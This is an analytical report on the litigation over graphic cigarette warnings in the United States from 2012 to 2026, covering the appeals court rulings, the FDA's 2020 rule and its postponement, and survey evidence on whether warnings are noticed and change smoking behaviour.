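A second uncertainty was whether judges would treat pictures as factual. The statement "Cigarettes cause cancer" is plainly factual. A photograph chosen partly because it frightens people may be factual too, but a judge could see it as an argument against smoking.

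### The Sixth Circuit upholds the statute

The federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee ruled first, in *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. USA* on March 19, 2012. Its judges wrote two main opinions, printed together as Clay and Stranch (2012). According to the law review article *Fair Warning*, the panel disagreed about only one of the provisions it upheld, the graphics requirement.

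Judge Jane Stranch, joined by Judge Michael Barrett, wrote for the majority on that question. She applied *Zauderer* and found the warnings reasonably related to preventing deception, according to Justia's summary of *Disc. Tobacco City & Lottery, Inc. v. United States* (2012). The companies had challenged the graphics requirement as a whole, so it wasn't enough to show that the FDA might choose a bad picture. Stranch reasoned that some pictures could simply convey facts, such as one showing a smoker's damaged lungs beside healthy ones.

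Judge Eric Clay dissented on the graphics. He accepted that the government could require large factual warnings in words, but he thought the pictures would work by frightening smokers and manipulating their emotions, and that this went beyond disclosing facts.

All three judges therefore accepted the nine statements in the large format Congress had chosen. Even under Clay's opinion, text-only warnings could cover half of the front and back of every pack.

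The majority upheld the statute without deciding whether the FDA's nine images were constitutional, since those images were not part of the case.

### The D.C. Circuit strikes down the rule

Five tobacco companies had sued in Washington over the images. A district judge temporarily blocked the rule in November 2011 and ruled for the companies in February 2012, applying strict scrutiny. On August 24, 2012, the federal appeals court in Washington affirmed by two votes to one, but used the *Central Hudson* test. Twenty-two states filed a brief supporting the FDA, though none of them could have required such a warning itself.

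The companies did not challenge the nine statements in this case. They told the court they could accept the new text on the side of the pack, at the bottom of the front, or with less shocking pictures.

Judge Janice Rogers Brown, writing for the majority, gave two reasons for refusing to apply *Zauderer*. First, she read that case as covering only disclosures that prevent deception. The 2009 act had already banned misleading terms such as "light", and the FDA had not shown that packs would deceive people without the pictures. The states argued that the companies' decades of lies had left misunderstandings that the pictures would help correct. Brown replied that the FDA had not presented the rule as correcting any past claim.

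Her second reason was that the pictures were not purely factual. She called them "unabashed attempts to evoke emotion" and to "browbeat consumers into quitting". The FDA had weakened its own case in 2010 by announcing that every pack would become a "mini billboard" for its message against smoking.

The companies objected to five of the nine images in particular. Brown agreed with most of these objections, but Judge Judith Rogers, who dissented, thought each image made sense beside its text.

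| Image and text | Objection | Rogers's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Man smoking through a hole in his throat: "Cigarettes are addictive" | Suggests that this operation is a common result of smoking | Some people cannot stop even after cancer surgery |
| Man with staples in his chest: "Smoking can kill you" | Autopsies are not a common result of smoking | The scar simply shows that he is dead |
| Baby surrounded by smoke: "Tobacco smoke can harm your children" | Gives no health information | Children inhale the smoke of adults near them |
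| Woman crying: "Tobacco smoke causes fatal lung disease in nonsmokers" | Gives no health information | Illness from secondhand smoke causes suffering |
| Man in an "I QUIT" T-shirt: "Quitting smoking now greatly reduces serious risks to your health" | Gives no health information | He quit, and he is alive and healthy |

Rogers's argument is stronger for the throat and autopsy images, which illustrate the sentences beside them quite directly. The photograph of the crying woman is harder to defend as factual, because it could accompany almost any sad message.

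Under *Central Hudson*, Brown then had to identify the rule's purpose. The FDA's lawyers said it was to communicate health risks effectively. Brown found that too vague, because the agency could define "effective" however it liked. She looked instead at the FDA's statements that it wanted to reduce the number of smokers, and asked for evidence that the pictures would do so.

Judge Janice Rogers Brown concluded that the FDA had not provided "a shred of evidence" that the picture warnings would reduce smoking. Studies in Canada and Australia showed that such warnings made smokers think more about quitting, but did not track whether they quit. One Australian study found more attempts to quit but no effect on short-term success. Canada's smoking rate fell from 24 percent to 21 percent between 2000 and 2002, but taxes and restrictions on public smoking also increased. The FDA's own estimate of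 the reduction in US smoking was close to zero. The court vacated the graphic warning requirement and sent the matter back to the agency.

The FDA had given the majority good reason to ask about smoking rates, since its proposal stated a "substantial interest" in reducing smoking. But few warning labels could pass the test Brown applied. Labels change at the same time as taxes, prices and public attitudes, so their separate effect on a national smoking rate is very hard to measure. The 1984 warnings stayed on packs even though the government had no evidence of such an effect for them either.

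A footnote in Brown's majority opinion seems plainly wrong. The FDA had found that many people did not know how addictive cigarettes are or how secondhand smoke affects others. Brown wrote that none of the proposed warnings addressed the gaps the agency had identified, but one of the nine says that cigarettes are addictive, and two concern the harm that smoke does to other people.

### Judge Rogers's dissent

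Rogers would have applied *Zauderer* and upheld everything except the telephone number. She thought cigarette packs could still mislead people because their warnings were small, old and easy to ignore. A month earlier, the same court had accepted that an airline advertisement misleads customers if its most prominent price leaves out taxes, even when the taxes are listed elsewhere. Rogers considered a cigarette pack that obscures the health risks in small type at least as misleading.

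She also said that a picture can upset people and still be factual. The FDA had cited research showing that people read and remember a warning better when it provokes a strong reaction. If an emotional response disqualified a warning, she argued, the government would have the least freedom to warn about the most dangerous products.

Rogers disagreed with Brown mainly over the purpose of the rule. The FDA had called communicating health risks its "primary goal", and she thought this was a substantial interest in its own right, so the agency did not have to prove that anyone would quit. She thought the study of 18,000 people and the experience of other countries were enough to show that more people would notice and understand the warnings, and she would have upheld the images even under *Central Hudson*.

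The telephone number was different because customers would read "QUIT NOW" in it while deciding whether to buy. The FDA had not explained why a leaflet inside the pack would not work as well. Rogers would have removed the number and kept the rest of the rule.

None of the six judges in the two appeals voted against the nine statements themselves. The 1984 text stayed in force anyway, because Congress had tied the new statements' start date to the rule that the D.C. Circuit struck down.

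### The government gives up the rule

In October 2012, the government asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The FDA's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2012) cited the Sixth Circuit's ruling on the statute. The D.C. Circuit refused in December. In *Image-based required disclosures are unconstitutional* (2012), the law professor Rebecca Tushnet expected the Supreme Court to take the case if the government asked.

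In March 2013 the government announced that it would not appeal to the Supreme Court, and the FDA undertook to redesign the warnings to fit the ruling, as Tobacco Control Laws' *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration* (2012) reports. An appeal carried some risk, because a loss could have weakened other disclosure laws and made a second picture rule harder to defend. But starting again meant new images, new research and another round of public comments, and the old text warnings would stay on packs in the meantime.

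The companies did appeal their loss in the Sixth Circuit, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on April 22, 2013, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. United States of America* (2012). The law requiring picture warnings was therefore valid, but no rule existed to put it into effect. The statute set a deadline only for the first rule. The FDA had met that deadline, and the statute had no provision for what should happen if a court struck the rule down.

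In July 2014, in *American Meat Institute v. USDA*, a case about country-of-origin labels on meat, the full D.C. Circuit overruled part of the 2012 decision. It held that *Zauderer* can apply to factual, uncontroversial disclosures that serve interests other than preventing deception. That removed Brown's first reason for rejecting the lenient test. The court did not overrule her second reason, that the pictures were not purely factual, so the 2011 images might have failed even under the new reading. The decision made a future rule easier to defend, but it did not restore the 2011 rule, and the FDA had not yet proposed a new one.

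## 2013 to 2026: the second picture rule and the courts

After the government gave up its first picture rule in March 2013, the FDA took more than six years to propose another. Congress had set no deadline for a second attempt, so the pressure came from health groups, which sued in 2016 and won a timetable from a federal judge in Massachusetts. The FDA published its proposal on August 16, 2019, nearly seven years after the D.C. Circuit struck down the first rule, and issued the final rule on March 18, 2020.

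The D.C. Circuit had faulted the FDA for not proving that pictures would reduce smoking, so the agency gave the second rule a different purpose. That purpose helped the rule survive a First Amendment challenge. But the FDA also replaced most of the warning text that Congress had written, which gave the tobacco companies another argument, and in August 2026 they used it to keep the rule on hold.

### From nine warnings to eleven

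The FDA relied on its power to "adjust" the labels, which it may use only if it finds that a change would improve public understanding of the risks. It could instead have put new pictures beside the nine sentences from 2009.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Georgia described how the FDA developed its new warnings in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2025). Staff reviewed the research on what people know about smoking, held sixteen focus groups and drafted fifteen new sentences. In a first large study, a control group read Congress's nine sentences, and each other group read eight of those and one of the FDA's. Participants said whether a warning was new to them and whether they had learned something from it. Ten of the fifteen new sentences scored higher than Congress's text on both measures.

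The second study added pictures to those ten sentences and to five that Congress wrote, and compared the results with the 1984 warnings. The FDA proposed thirteen warnings, each pairing text with a picture, in 2019 and kept eleven in the final rule.

Warnings about unfamiliar facts score higher on both measures. Nearly everyone has heard that cigarettes cause cancer, so people learn little from that warning, while a warning about diabetes surprises many of them. The resulting list of warnings was quite unlike the one in the statute.

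| Congress's text, 2009 | FDA's text, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Tobacco smoke can harm your children | The same sentence |
| Tobacco smoke causes fatal lung disease in nonsmokers | The same sentence |
| Cigarettes cause cancer | Smoking causes head and neck cancer; Smoking causes bladder cancer, which can lead to bloody urine |
| Cigarettes cause fatal lung disease | Smoking causes COPD, a lung disease that can be fatal |
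| Cigarettes cause strokes and heart disease | Smoking can cause heart disease and strokes by clogging arteries |
| Smoking during pregnancy can harm your baby | Smoking during pregnancy stunts fetal growth |
| Cigarettes are addictive | None |
| Smoking can kill you | None |
| Quitting smoking now greatly reduces serious risks to your health | None |
| None | Smoking causes cataracts, which can lead to blindness |
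| None | Smoking causes type 2 diabetes, which raises blood sugar |
| None | Smoking reduces blood flow, which can cause erectile dysfunction |
| None | Smoking reduces blood flow to the limbs, which can require amputation |

The FDA's list covered much of the medical evidence that Congress had left out, including evidence on bladder cancer and cataracts. But it dropped addiction, the most serious omission from the 1984 warnings, which Koop had tried to have included forty years ago. Even if the 2020 rule took effect, cigarette packs would still not have to carry a warning that smoking is addictive. The agency's page on the rule, *Cigarette Labeling and Health Warning Requirements*, describes the new warnings as covering "lesser-known, but serious" risks. That focus is defensible for a list that adds to what people know, but it is a stranger choice here because the list replaces every other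 warning on the pack.

The agency may have dropped the sentence about quitting because the D.C. Circuit had objected in 2012 to warnings that told people what to do. Judge J. Campbell Barker, who heard the Texas case, thought this could explain the omission.

The same ruling probably explains the rule's stated purpose. In 2020 the agency wrote that the rule was meant to increase public understanding of the harm smoking does, not to get people to quit or keep them from starting. Its studies could measure something close to such understanding.

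The economic analysis followed the same approach and gave no estimate of lives saved, which Califf thinks most people would find odd. The FDA had good reason to leave it out, since the D.C. Circuit had used the agency's own small estimate of the effect on smoking against the first rule. Califf reports that the FDA did estimate the cost of compliance, at $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion over ten years, depending on the discount rate.

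### The First Amendment ruling and its reversal

R.J. Reynolds, several other cigarette makers and a group of retailers sued on April 3, 2020, in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas. They challenged both the FDA's rule and the statute's requirement for picture warnings. Philip Morris filed a similar case in Washington, which ended after the companies won in Texas, according to ACS CAN.

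The rule was due to take effect on June 18, 2021, fifteen months after publication (Federal Register, 2022). The court postponed that date several times while it considered the case.

These postponements also delayed the nine sentences in the statute. Read literally, the 2009 act required the new text 15 months after the FDA issued the picture rule, whatever happened to the rule afterward. But the FDA and the companies agreed that the 15 months run only while the rule is in effect, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas accepted that reading, as it explained in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. United States Food And Drug Administration* (2022). A literal reading would have required the new text on packs without valid pictures, which Congress may not have intended. Still, the government gave up an argument that could have replaced the 1984 warnings in 2021.

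On December 7, 2022, Barker ruled that the warnings violated the First Amendment and vacated the rule. He found that viewers could reasonably interpret each picture in more than one way, and that the FDA had not shown all the interpretations to be true. He therefore concluded that the warnings did not qualify for the lenient *Zauderer* test.

The Fifth Circuit reversed Barker on March 21, 2024. It reasoned that people interpret a picture using the words beside it, so a plain factual sentence removes the ambiguity he saw. The companies had also complained that some pictures showed rare conditions, but the judges found no case that required the government to illustrate only the most common result of a disease. They accepted that a picture might upset people, but considered this incidental to helping people remember the information.

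The Fifth Circuit also accepted the FDA's new purpose, holding that informing the public about the risks of smoking is a legitimate aim whether or not anyone quits. The D.C. Circuit had rejected much the same argument twelve years earlier for being too vague.

The full Fifth Circuit refused to rehear the case in May 2024. R.J. Reynolds then asked the Supreme Court to review the case, arguing that the Fifth Circuit's ruling had created an unjustified conflict among the appeals courts (Atkins, 2024, *Tobacco Cos. Ask Justices To Review FDA's New Warnings*). The Court declined in November, which left the ruling binding on Judge Barker but did not endorse its reasoning.

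The FDA had already announced in September 2024 that it would generally start enforcing the rule on December 12, 2025, which gave picture warnings their first realistic start date since 2012. Packs made before December 12 would have another 30 days. The FDA chose a 15-month transition to match the one in the statute.

### Nine is not eleven

The Fifth Circuit sent the companies' second group of claims back to Barker. These rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. The act lets a court set aside a rule that exceeds the agency's powers, that the agency cannot reasonably explain, or that it adopted by a faulty procedure.

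On January 13, 2025, eleven months before enforcement was due to begin, Barker postponed the rule again. His order, which Tobacco Control Laws reproduces, rests mainly on the number of warnings. The statute makes it unlawful to sell a pack without "one of the following labels" and then lists nine. Barker considered a hypothetical rule that repeated those nine exactly and added two more. Two of the eleven required warnings, or 18 percent, would then be ones that the statute made it unlawful to use in place of the nine.

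The FDA answered that Congress had never written "exactly nine" and that the list was a starting point the agency could change, because its power to "adjust" the labels covers their text as well as their pictures and layout. It saw little reason why adding two warnings should matter if it could already rewrite all nine, particularly since eleven are not much harder to print.

Barker rejected this based on the wording. He read "the text" of "any of the label requirements" as the text of an item already on the list, so even a power to rewrite all nine would not include a power to add a tenth. He also thought Congress could reasonably have cared about the number of warnings, since each extra one requires more design work and more engraved printing cylinders, and makes it harder to distribute all the warnings evenly.

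The Fifth Circuit upheld the postponement on August 18, 2026. Willett observed that the list contains no phrase such as "including", and that the rules on type size, placement and rotation all refer back to it. A diner offered "one of the following sides", he wrote, would not think she could order something that was not on the menu. He also found that to adjust something means to modify what already exists. The Washington Legal Foundation, which had supported the companies in court, noted in a statement that the FDA had issued eleven warnings instead of the nine listed and had left two of the nine unchanged (WLF 2026).

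The courts have the stronger argument about the number of warnings. Congress specified these labels in great detail, down to the point size, and its list of features the FDA could adjust does not include the number of warnings. The FDA's first rule had also kept to nine.

But if the phrase "one of the following labels" rules out other labels, it would also seem to rule out any rewriting of the nine listed sentences, since a pack with the FDA's sentence about COPD does not carry one of them either. Yet Congress plainly allowed some adjustment of the "text". Barker avoided this problem by assuming, for the sake of argument, that the FDA could rewrite the nine, and then considered that question separately.

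Barker found good arguments on both sides of whether the FDA's power to adjust the "text" of the labels covers their wording or only its appearance. "Text" ordinarily means words, and the statute describes an adjustment as a "change". It also requires the FDA to find that the change would improve public understanding, which would be an odd condition if the power covered only typography. But the FDA had conceded that "text" refers only to how the words look in another provision of the 2009 act on adjusting the labels. Barker thought both the companies and the FDA had a substantial chance of winning on this point. The Fifth Circuit did not decide it.

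At the Fifth Circuit's hearing in February 2026, Judge Leslie Southwick asked whether there was "a middle ground" between treating Congress's words as almost fixed and letting the FDA change them as much as it had, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Mulls FDA's Power in Cigarette Health Warning Rule* (2026).

The companies did not argue that the number of warnings exceeded the FDA's power until they went to court. When Philip Morris commented on the proposed rule in 2019, it asked the FDA to cut the thirteen warnings to "either 12 or 9" because it doubted that its presses could distribute thirteen evenly. Twelve would also have exceeded the statutory list.

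Until 2024, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, four years after the FDA finished its rule, and Barker noted that he owed the agency's reading no deference. The FDA would have had a better chance under the old approach, but it might still have lost, since Barker and the Fifth Circuit both found the statute clear.

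### Why the courts did not keep nine of the eleven

A court that finds part of a rule invalid can sometimes remove that part and leave the rest. The FDA included a clause in the 2020 rule asking for this. Barker could not apply the clause because he would have had to choose which two warnings to remove, and all parties agreed at the hearing that the choice belonged to the FDA.

The FDA could have prevented this problem in 2020 by naming in the rule two warnings to drop if it could require only nine. Barker wrote that he would have followed such an instruction. The FDA also never told the Fifth Circuit which nine it would keep. A rule limited to nine warnings would still have faced the dispute over rewriting, but the companies would have lost their strongest argument.

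The postponement covers every cigarette company, including those that did not sue. The FDA wanted it to protect only the plaintiffs, citing *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that limited federal judges' power to issue orders protecting people outside a case. The Fifth Circuit replied that *CASA* did not concern the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows a court to postpone the rule itself. Judge James Ho did not join that part of the opinion.

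Barker was also concerned, as a practical matter, that if only some brands carried pictures of amputations and bladder cancer, smokers might conclude that the others were safer. This concern is sensible, but acting on it means that one district judge's view of the statute determines what appears on every pack.

Califf complains that companies can look for sympathetic courts, and mentions the Fifth Circuit's conservative reputation. The choice of court probably did matter. R.J. Reynolds is based in North Carolina but sued in eastern Texas, alongside Texas retailers. However, the Fifth Circuit had also given the FDA its most important victory, the First Amendment ruling of 2024. Califf also complains that a dispute over nine or eleven warnings is trivial beside the lives at stake. That complaint is easier to agree with, but judges cannot ignore a limit in a statute because the subject is important,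 and the FDA chose to test this one.

### The Georgia case

Philip Morris, a convenience store association and two local businesses filed a separate challenge in the federal court for the Southern District of Georgia on December 13, 2024, shortly after the Supreme Court turned down the companies that had sued in Texas.

On August 29, 2025, Judge Lisa Wood vacated the rule because the FDA had released reports on its studies but not all of the raw data. An agency must give the public a fair chance to comment on a proposed rule, and Wood found that the incomplete disclosure had kept Philip Morris and the retailers from commenting meaningfully. She acknowledged that earlier disclosure might not have changed the rule. She wrote that the decision to vacate it for such an error was "not made lightly", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia judge scraps FDA rule for cigarette packaging*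 (2025).

Barker had considered the same complaint seven months earlier and thought it would probably fail. The D.C. Circuit requires an agency to release the technical studies and data behind a proposal in time for comment, but Barker was bound by the more lenient Fifth Circuit, which has held that the public need not see "every bit of information" that influenced a decision.

The FDA therefore lost in both courts, but each judge accepted an argument that the other had rejected.

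| Question | Barker, Texas, January 2025 | Wood, Georgia, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Could the FDA require more than nine warnings? | Probably not | Yes |
| Could it replace Congress's wording? | Unclear | Yes, if it made the required finding |
| Did its studies reasonably measure public understanding? | Probably | Yes |
| Did it have to publish the raw data? | Probably not | Yes |
| Result | Rule postponed | Rule vacated |

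Both judges thought the studies were good enough for an agency decision, though Barker quoted one outside reviewer who had called them "deeply flawed". The companies had objected that asking people whether they had learned something does not show that they understood it, and that the participants did not represent the whole country. The FDA had admitted the second point.

The disclosure requirement lets outsiders check an agency's claims, though Wood's ruling seems harsh for an error that may have changed nothing. The FDA had justified the rule by claiming that its sentences taught people more than Congress's did, and nobody outside the agency could verify that without the data. The court-ordered timetable may have contributed to the problem, since it left only seven months between the proposal and the final rule. When the FDA released additional reports on its smaller studies, it gave the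 public 15 days to respond.

### Whether the preemption section gives the FDA power

The two courts disagree most sharply about the clause that has kept other warnings off the pack since 1965. In 2009, Congress added an exception for "additional or different statements" that the health secretary, acting through the FDA, requires under the Tobacco Control Act.

Wood read the exception as giving the FDA power to require "additional or different statements", which its regulation did. On this reading, Congress would hardly have mentioned additional statements if it had meant to limit the agency to the nine on the list.

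The Fifth Circuit read the provision only as an exception to preemption. A preemption clause determines which requirements survive a federal ban, and an agency must find its authority to impose a requirement elsewhere. The exception applies only to statements that the FDA requires "pursuant to" other provisions, so Judge Willett concluded that the FDA must already have valid authority for the exception to apply. He also gave examples of statements the exception could cover even if it did not cover the nine warnings, such as "sale only allowed in the United States".

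Willett's reading fits the words better. If a parent tells a child not to leave the house except as the school requires, that does not let the school require anything it likes. Willett's examples also answer Wood's best point, because they show what the word "additional" can refer to if Willett is right.

One of his criticisms of Wood is less fair. He argued that her interpretation would let the FDA avoid the condition attached to its power to adjust, which is a finding that the change would improve public understanding. But Wood had said that the FDA must make that finding before it adds a warning, though she did not explain why a condition in one section would limit a power she had found in another.

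The answer also affects how future warnings can be added. If Wood is right, Congress gave the FDA the power to add a warning whenever new medical evidence justifies one, which had long required a statute. If Willett is right, Congress exempted the FDA from the bar on other statements but gave it no general power to write them, so a tenth warning would need another act of Congress, as a fifth did in 1988.

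### The harm from delay

A court deciding whether to postpone a rule before a final judgment must consider who is likely to win, how the harm to each side compares, and what would serve the public interest. The Fifth Circuit found that all three favored the companies.

The companies would have to spend money redesigning their packs and changing their printing and distribution before the case was over. They could not recover that money even if they won, because the federal government is generally immune from claims for damages.

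The court saw little harm in delaying the picture warnings. The FDA had disclaimed any effect on smoking and aimed only to inform people "in the abstract". The Surgeon General's warnings "remain in force". No picture warning had taken effect in the seventeen years since the 2009 act, so Willett thought keeping things as they were for "a bit longer" would do no meaningful damage.

This part of the opinion is open to two objections. First, the FDA wanted to replace the warnings still in force because it had concluded that people do not notice them, so their presence on packs does not show that smokers are getting the information. Second, the court reasoned that after seventeen years of delay, more delay would be harmless. Lawsuits caused several of those years of delay, and on this reasoning each postponement makes the next one easier to justify.

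Delaying the rule can still do harm, even though the rule promised only to inform people. Someone who starts smoking in 2026 sees the 1984 text on the pack, and an FDA win in 2029 would come too late to inform that person's decision to start.

The FDA bears some of the blame, because it did not contest the balance of harms until its reply brief. Its statement of purpose also hurt it. By disclaiming any effect on smoking, the agency had avoided the demand for proof that defeated the first rule, but it had also given up the strongest reason for urgency. The Fifth Circuit thus treated public understanding as important enough to justify compelling the companies to speak, but not urgent enough to outweigh their printing costs. These positions are legally consistent, since the lenient First Amendment test requires only a legitimate interest, while a judge deciding whether to postpone a rule must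 weigh each side's losses. But they make an informational rule hard to defend whenever a company asks for a delay.

### The labels in December 2026

Cigarette packs still carry the four warnings from 1984. A court in Texas has postponed the 2020 rule and a court in Georgia has vacated it, on separate grounds. The FDA would have to get both orders lifted to put the rule's eleven warnings on packs.

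The FDA appealed the Georgia order to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Georgia, Florida and Alabama, on October 27, 2025, according to Tobacco Law Blog's *FDA Takes Cigarette Graphic Health Warnings Fight to Eleventh Circuit* (2025). In a brief filed around the end of January 2026, the agency argued that missing raw data did not justify throwing out the rule. Philip Morris filed its answer in April. There was no public sign of a decision by early December.

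Under the usual deadlines, the FDA had until October 2 to ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the Texas case and until November 16 to ask the Supreme Court to review it, though courts can extend both. No request has become public. The agency has not announced a replacement rule, and in September its web page on the warnings did not mention the August ruling.

The Fifth Circuit's decision is preliminary. It held that the companies are likely to win, and Barker has yet to issue a final judgment. He is unlikely to change his mind about the number of warnings now that the appeals court has agreed with him, and if he did, he would still have to rule on the companies' claim about rewriting. Regulatory Oversight considers it increasingly unlikely that the FDA will prevail in both circuits.

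A victory in the Eleventh Circuit would help mainly by setting up an appeal to the Supreme Court. If the Eleventh Circuit adopted Wood's reading of the preemption section, two appeals courts would disagree about the FDA's power over the same label, and the Supreme Court often takes cases to settle such conflicts. But the Eleventh Circuit could rule on the raw data alone, without interpreting the preemption section.

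The FDA could also start again with nine warnings. The safest version would pair each of Congress's exact sentences with a new picture. That would meet the Fifth Circuit's objection, make the dispute over "adjust" irrelevant, and finally put "Cigarettes are addictive" on the pack. The agency would not have to prove that its text was better than Congress's, so its case would depend less on the studies, though it would still be wise to publish all the data.

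Such a rule would have a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, at least in Texas. Barker wrote that the nine sentences would survive under the Fifth Circuit's precedent, even the one that urges people to quit. Another court might be more skeptical of the pictures. The D.C. Circuit has never withdrawn its 2012 finding that the first set of pictures was not purely factual.

A bolder version would pick nine of the FDA's eleven warnings, which could preserve most of the newer medical information and much of the agency's research. FBT Gibbons' *FDA's Graphic Warnings Rule for Cigarette Packaging Remains on Hold*, a law firm's analysis, reads the August ruling as still allowing the FDA to change the text of the statute's nine warnings but not to add new categories of warning. On that reading, the FDA could probably turn "Cigarettes cause cancer" into a sentence about bladder cancer,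 but might not be able to turn "Cigarettes are addictive" into one about diabetes. Any nine of the eleven would include at least two of the four warnings that have no counterpart in the statute.

If the FDA proposed either version in January 2027 and moved as fast as it did in 2019 and 2020, it would finish the rule that August, and the 15-month transition would last until November 2028. This assumes no lawsuit, but tobacco companies have challenged both rules so far. If the agency did nothing, health groups might sue over the delay again, but last time they waited more than three years to sue, and the FDA took another three to finish the rule.

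Congress could act more quickly by approving the eleven warnings or giving the FDA clear authority to change their number and wording. It could also let the nine warnings it wrote take effect without pictures, as it did for smokeless tobacco in 2009.

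## What the unchanged warnings cost: the evidence

The Fifth Circuit left the picture rule on hold in August 2026, reasoning that a little more time under the 1984 warnings would do no meaningful damage. Most of the evidence on that question comes from countries that changed their labels while the United States did not. A label can fail because a smoker never notices it, learns nothing from it, or learns something but doesn't try to quit. Most people who do try to quit start smoking again. There is strong evidence that Americans noticed the old warnings less than they would have noticed new ones, but much weaker evidence that more of them smoked as a result.

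### Whether smokers notice the label

In the late 1980s, a team led by Paul Fischer tracked the eye movements of 61 teenagers as they looked at cigarette advertisements. The teenagers spent about 8 percent of their viewing time on the warning, and in more than 40 percent of cases they never looked at it. The pack label, which Congress had not enlarged in 1984, was probably even easier to miss.

The best comparison between countries comes from the International Tobacco Control survey, which interviewed smokers by telephone every year. *Text and Graphic Warnings on Cigarette Packages* (Hammond, Fong and colleagues, 2007) draws on the survey's interviews with 14,975 smokers between 2002 and 2005. In the first round, Americans were half as likely as Canadians to say they noticed the warnings often or very often.

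| Country | Warnings in 2002 | Smokers who often noticed them |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 16 pictures with text, on half of the pack's main faces | 60% |
| Australia | 6 texts, on 25% of the front and 35% of the back | 52% |
| Britain | 6 texts, on 6% of the main faces | 44% |
| United States | 4 texts, on the side | 30% |

Smokers in these countries differ in other ways, so the table alone does not prove that the labels caused the gap. Britain is a better test because it changed its labels during the survey. In January 2003 it introduced much larger warnings, and the share of British smokers who often noticed the labels rose from 44 to 82 percent within months. There was no similar rise in the other three countries. By 2005 the British figure had fallen to 68 percent, still far above the American one.

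The new British warnings had no pictures, which matters for the American case because the courts objected to the FDA's pictures and its choice of texts, but not to large type. Printing the nine sentences Congress wrote in 2009 across half of the front and back of every pack would probably have recovered much of the attention the old warnings had lost, even without graphics.

Warnings that more smokers noticed did not always change behavior more. After Britain changed its labels, 12.4 percent of British smokers said the warnings had stopped them from having a cigarette they were about to smoke. The American figure was 10.1 percent, slightly above Australia's 9.7 percent, even though far fewer Americans noticed their labels. Pictures may have had more effect on behavior. Hammond and colleagues compared British and Canadian smokers two and a half years after each country's new labels came in.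 The British were more likely to notice their labels, but the Canadians were more likely to say the warnings had made them skip a cigarette (14.5 against 10.3 percent) or think about quitting (45 against 38 percent).

*Impact of graphic and text warnings on cigarette packs* (Borland, Wilson and colleagues, 2009) found that every type of warning studied lost some of its effect over time, although stronger warnings kept theirs longer. *Changes in effectiveness of cigarette health warnings over time* (Hitchman, Driezen and colleagues, 2014) followed 5,309 Canadian and 6,412 American smokers from 2002 to 2011. Canada's picture warnings lost more of their effect than the American text warnings, probably because they were still new in 2002, but they remained more effective throughout. The American warnings were already 17 years old in 2002, and they also became less effective during the study.

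Canada responded to this problem by renewing its labels, though slowly. According to *Evaluating early implementation of the innovative Canadian policy of cigarette stick warnings* (2025), it replaced its pictures in 2012 and enlarged them from half to three quarters of the front and back of the pack. In 2024 it replaced them again and became the first country to require warnings on individual cigarettes. If the FDA's first nine pictures had reached American packs in 2012 as planned, they would now be fourteen years old, and the 2009 act sets no schedule for replacing them. The United States therefore also lost the habit of revising its labels, and a single successful rule would not have restored it.

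### What smokers know

In late 2002 the same survey tested the health knowledge of 9,058 smokers in the four countries. Most knew that smoking causes lung cancer and heart disease. More than a quarter did not believe that it causes stroke, and fewer than half believed that it causes impotence.

Impotence makes a useful test because Canada was the only one of the four countries to mention it on cigarette packs. Canadian smokers were almost twice as likely as smokers in the other three countries to know about the risk. General publicity does not easily explain the gap, since about 60 percent of smokers in both Canada and the United States said they often came across information on the dangers of smoking. However, 84 percent of Canadian smokers named cigarette packs as a source, compared with 47 percent of American smokers.

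In 1998 and 1999, California spent $22 million on a media campaign that included messages about impotence. Afterward, Californian smokers were more likely than other American smokers to know that smoking can cause impotence, but no more likely than Canadian smokers, whose government had informed them through package warnings at almost no cost to itself.

People who already know more about the risks may pay more attention to warnings, which would explain some of the pattern in these results. Agreeing with an interviewer that smoking causes a disease also does not show that a person has any idea how likely the disease is.

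Still, the Canadian result supports the FDA's 2020 approach better than the agency's own research could. The FDA chose its new sentences partly by asking people whether they had learned anything from them, but people can forget what they learned by the next day. The Canadians surveyed in 2002 had lived with their warnings for almost two years, and many had evidently remembered one of the less familiar facts.

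The FDA never put a monetary value on this kind of learning. In its analysis of the 2019 proposal, it called the economic benefits too uncertain to quantify. In its later analysis, *Tobacco Products; Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements (Final Rule)* (2020), the FDA instead calculated that the rule's benefits would cover its costs if the information on each pack were worth about one cent. It did not show that the warnings would meet this low threshold.

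Some economists doubt that smokers needed more information. Irvine and Nguyen (2021) write in *Shock and awe or incentive-compatible harm reduction?* that few smokers are unaware that smoking is harmful. The economist Kip Viscusi analyzed a 1985 national survey in which people guessed, on average, that about 43 of every 100 smokers would get lung cancer. Smokers themselves guessed about 37. Viscusi put the true number at between 5 and 10. If he was right, a label stating the true risk might have reassured some smokers.

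His evidence seriously undermines the view that smokers have never heard that smoking is dangerous, but it mostly concerns lung cancer, the best-known risk and one that the 1984 warnings already name. A smoker can overestimate that risk and still not know about stroke, bladder cancer or the harm to other people. Smokers also tend to believe that the risks apply more to other smokers than to themselves. A teenager with an exaggerated fear of cancer may still underestimate how hard it is to quit. Updated warnings would probably have taught smokers little about lung cancer and rather more about the other risks.

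### Quit attempts on real packs

Most experiments on picture warnings have measured opinions and intentions. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, a meta-analysis of such experiments, found that pictures did better than text on 20 of 25 outcomes, including the intention to quit. Participants usually saw the warnings on a computer screen, and only one of the experiments tracked whether anyone smoked less.

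*Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) reports the main test on real packs. The researchers recruited 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina and randomly assigned each to one of eight warnings for four weeks. Participants brought an eight-day supply of cigarettes to a weekly appointment, where staff stuck labels on the packs while the participants filled in a survey.

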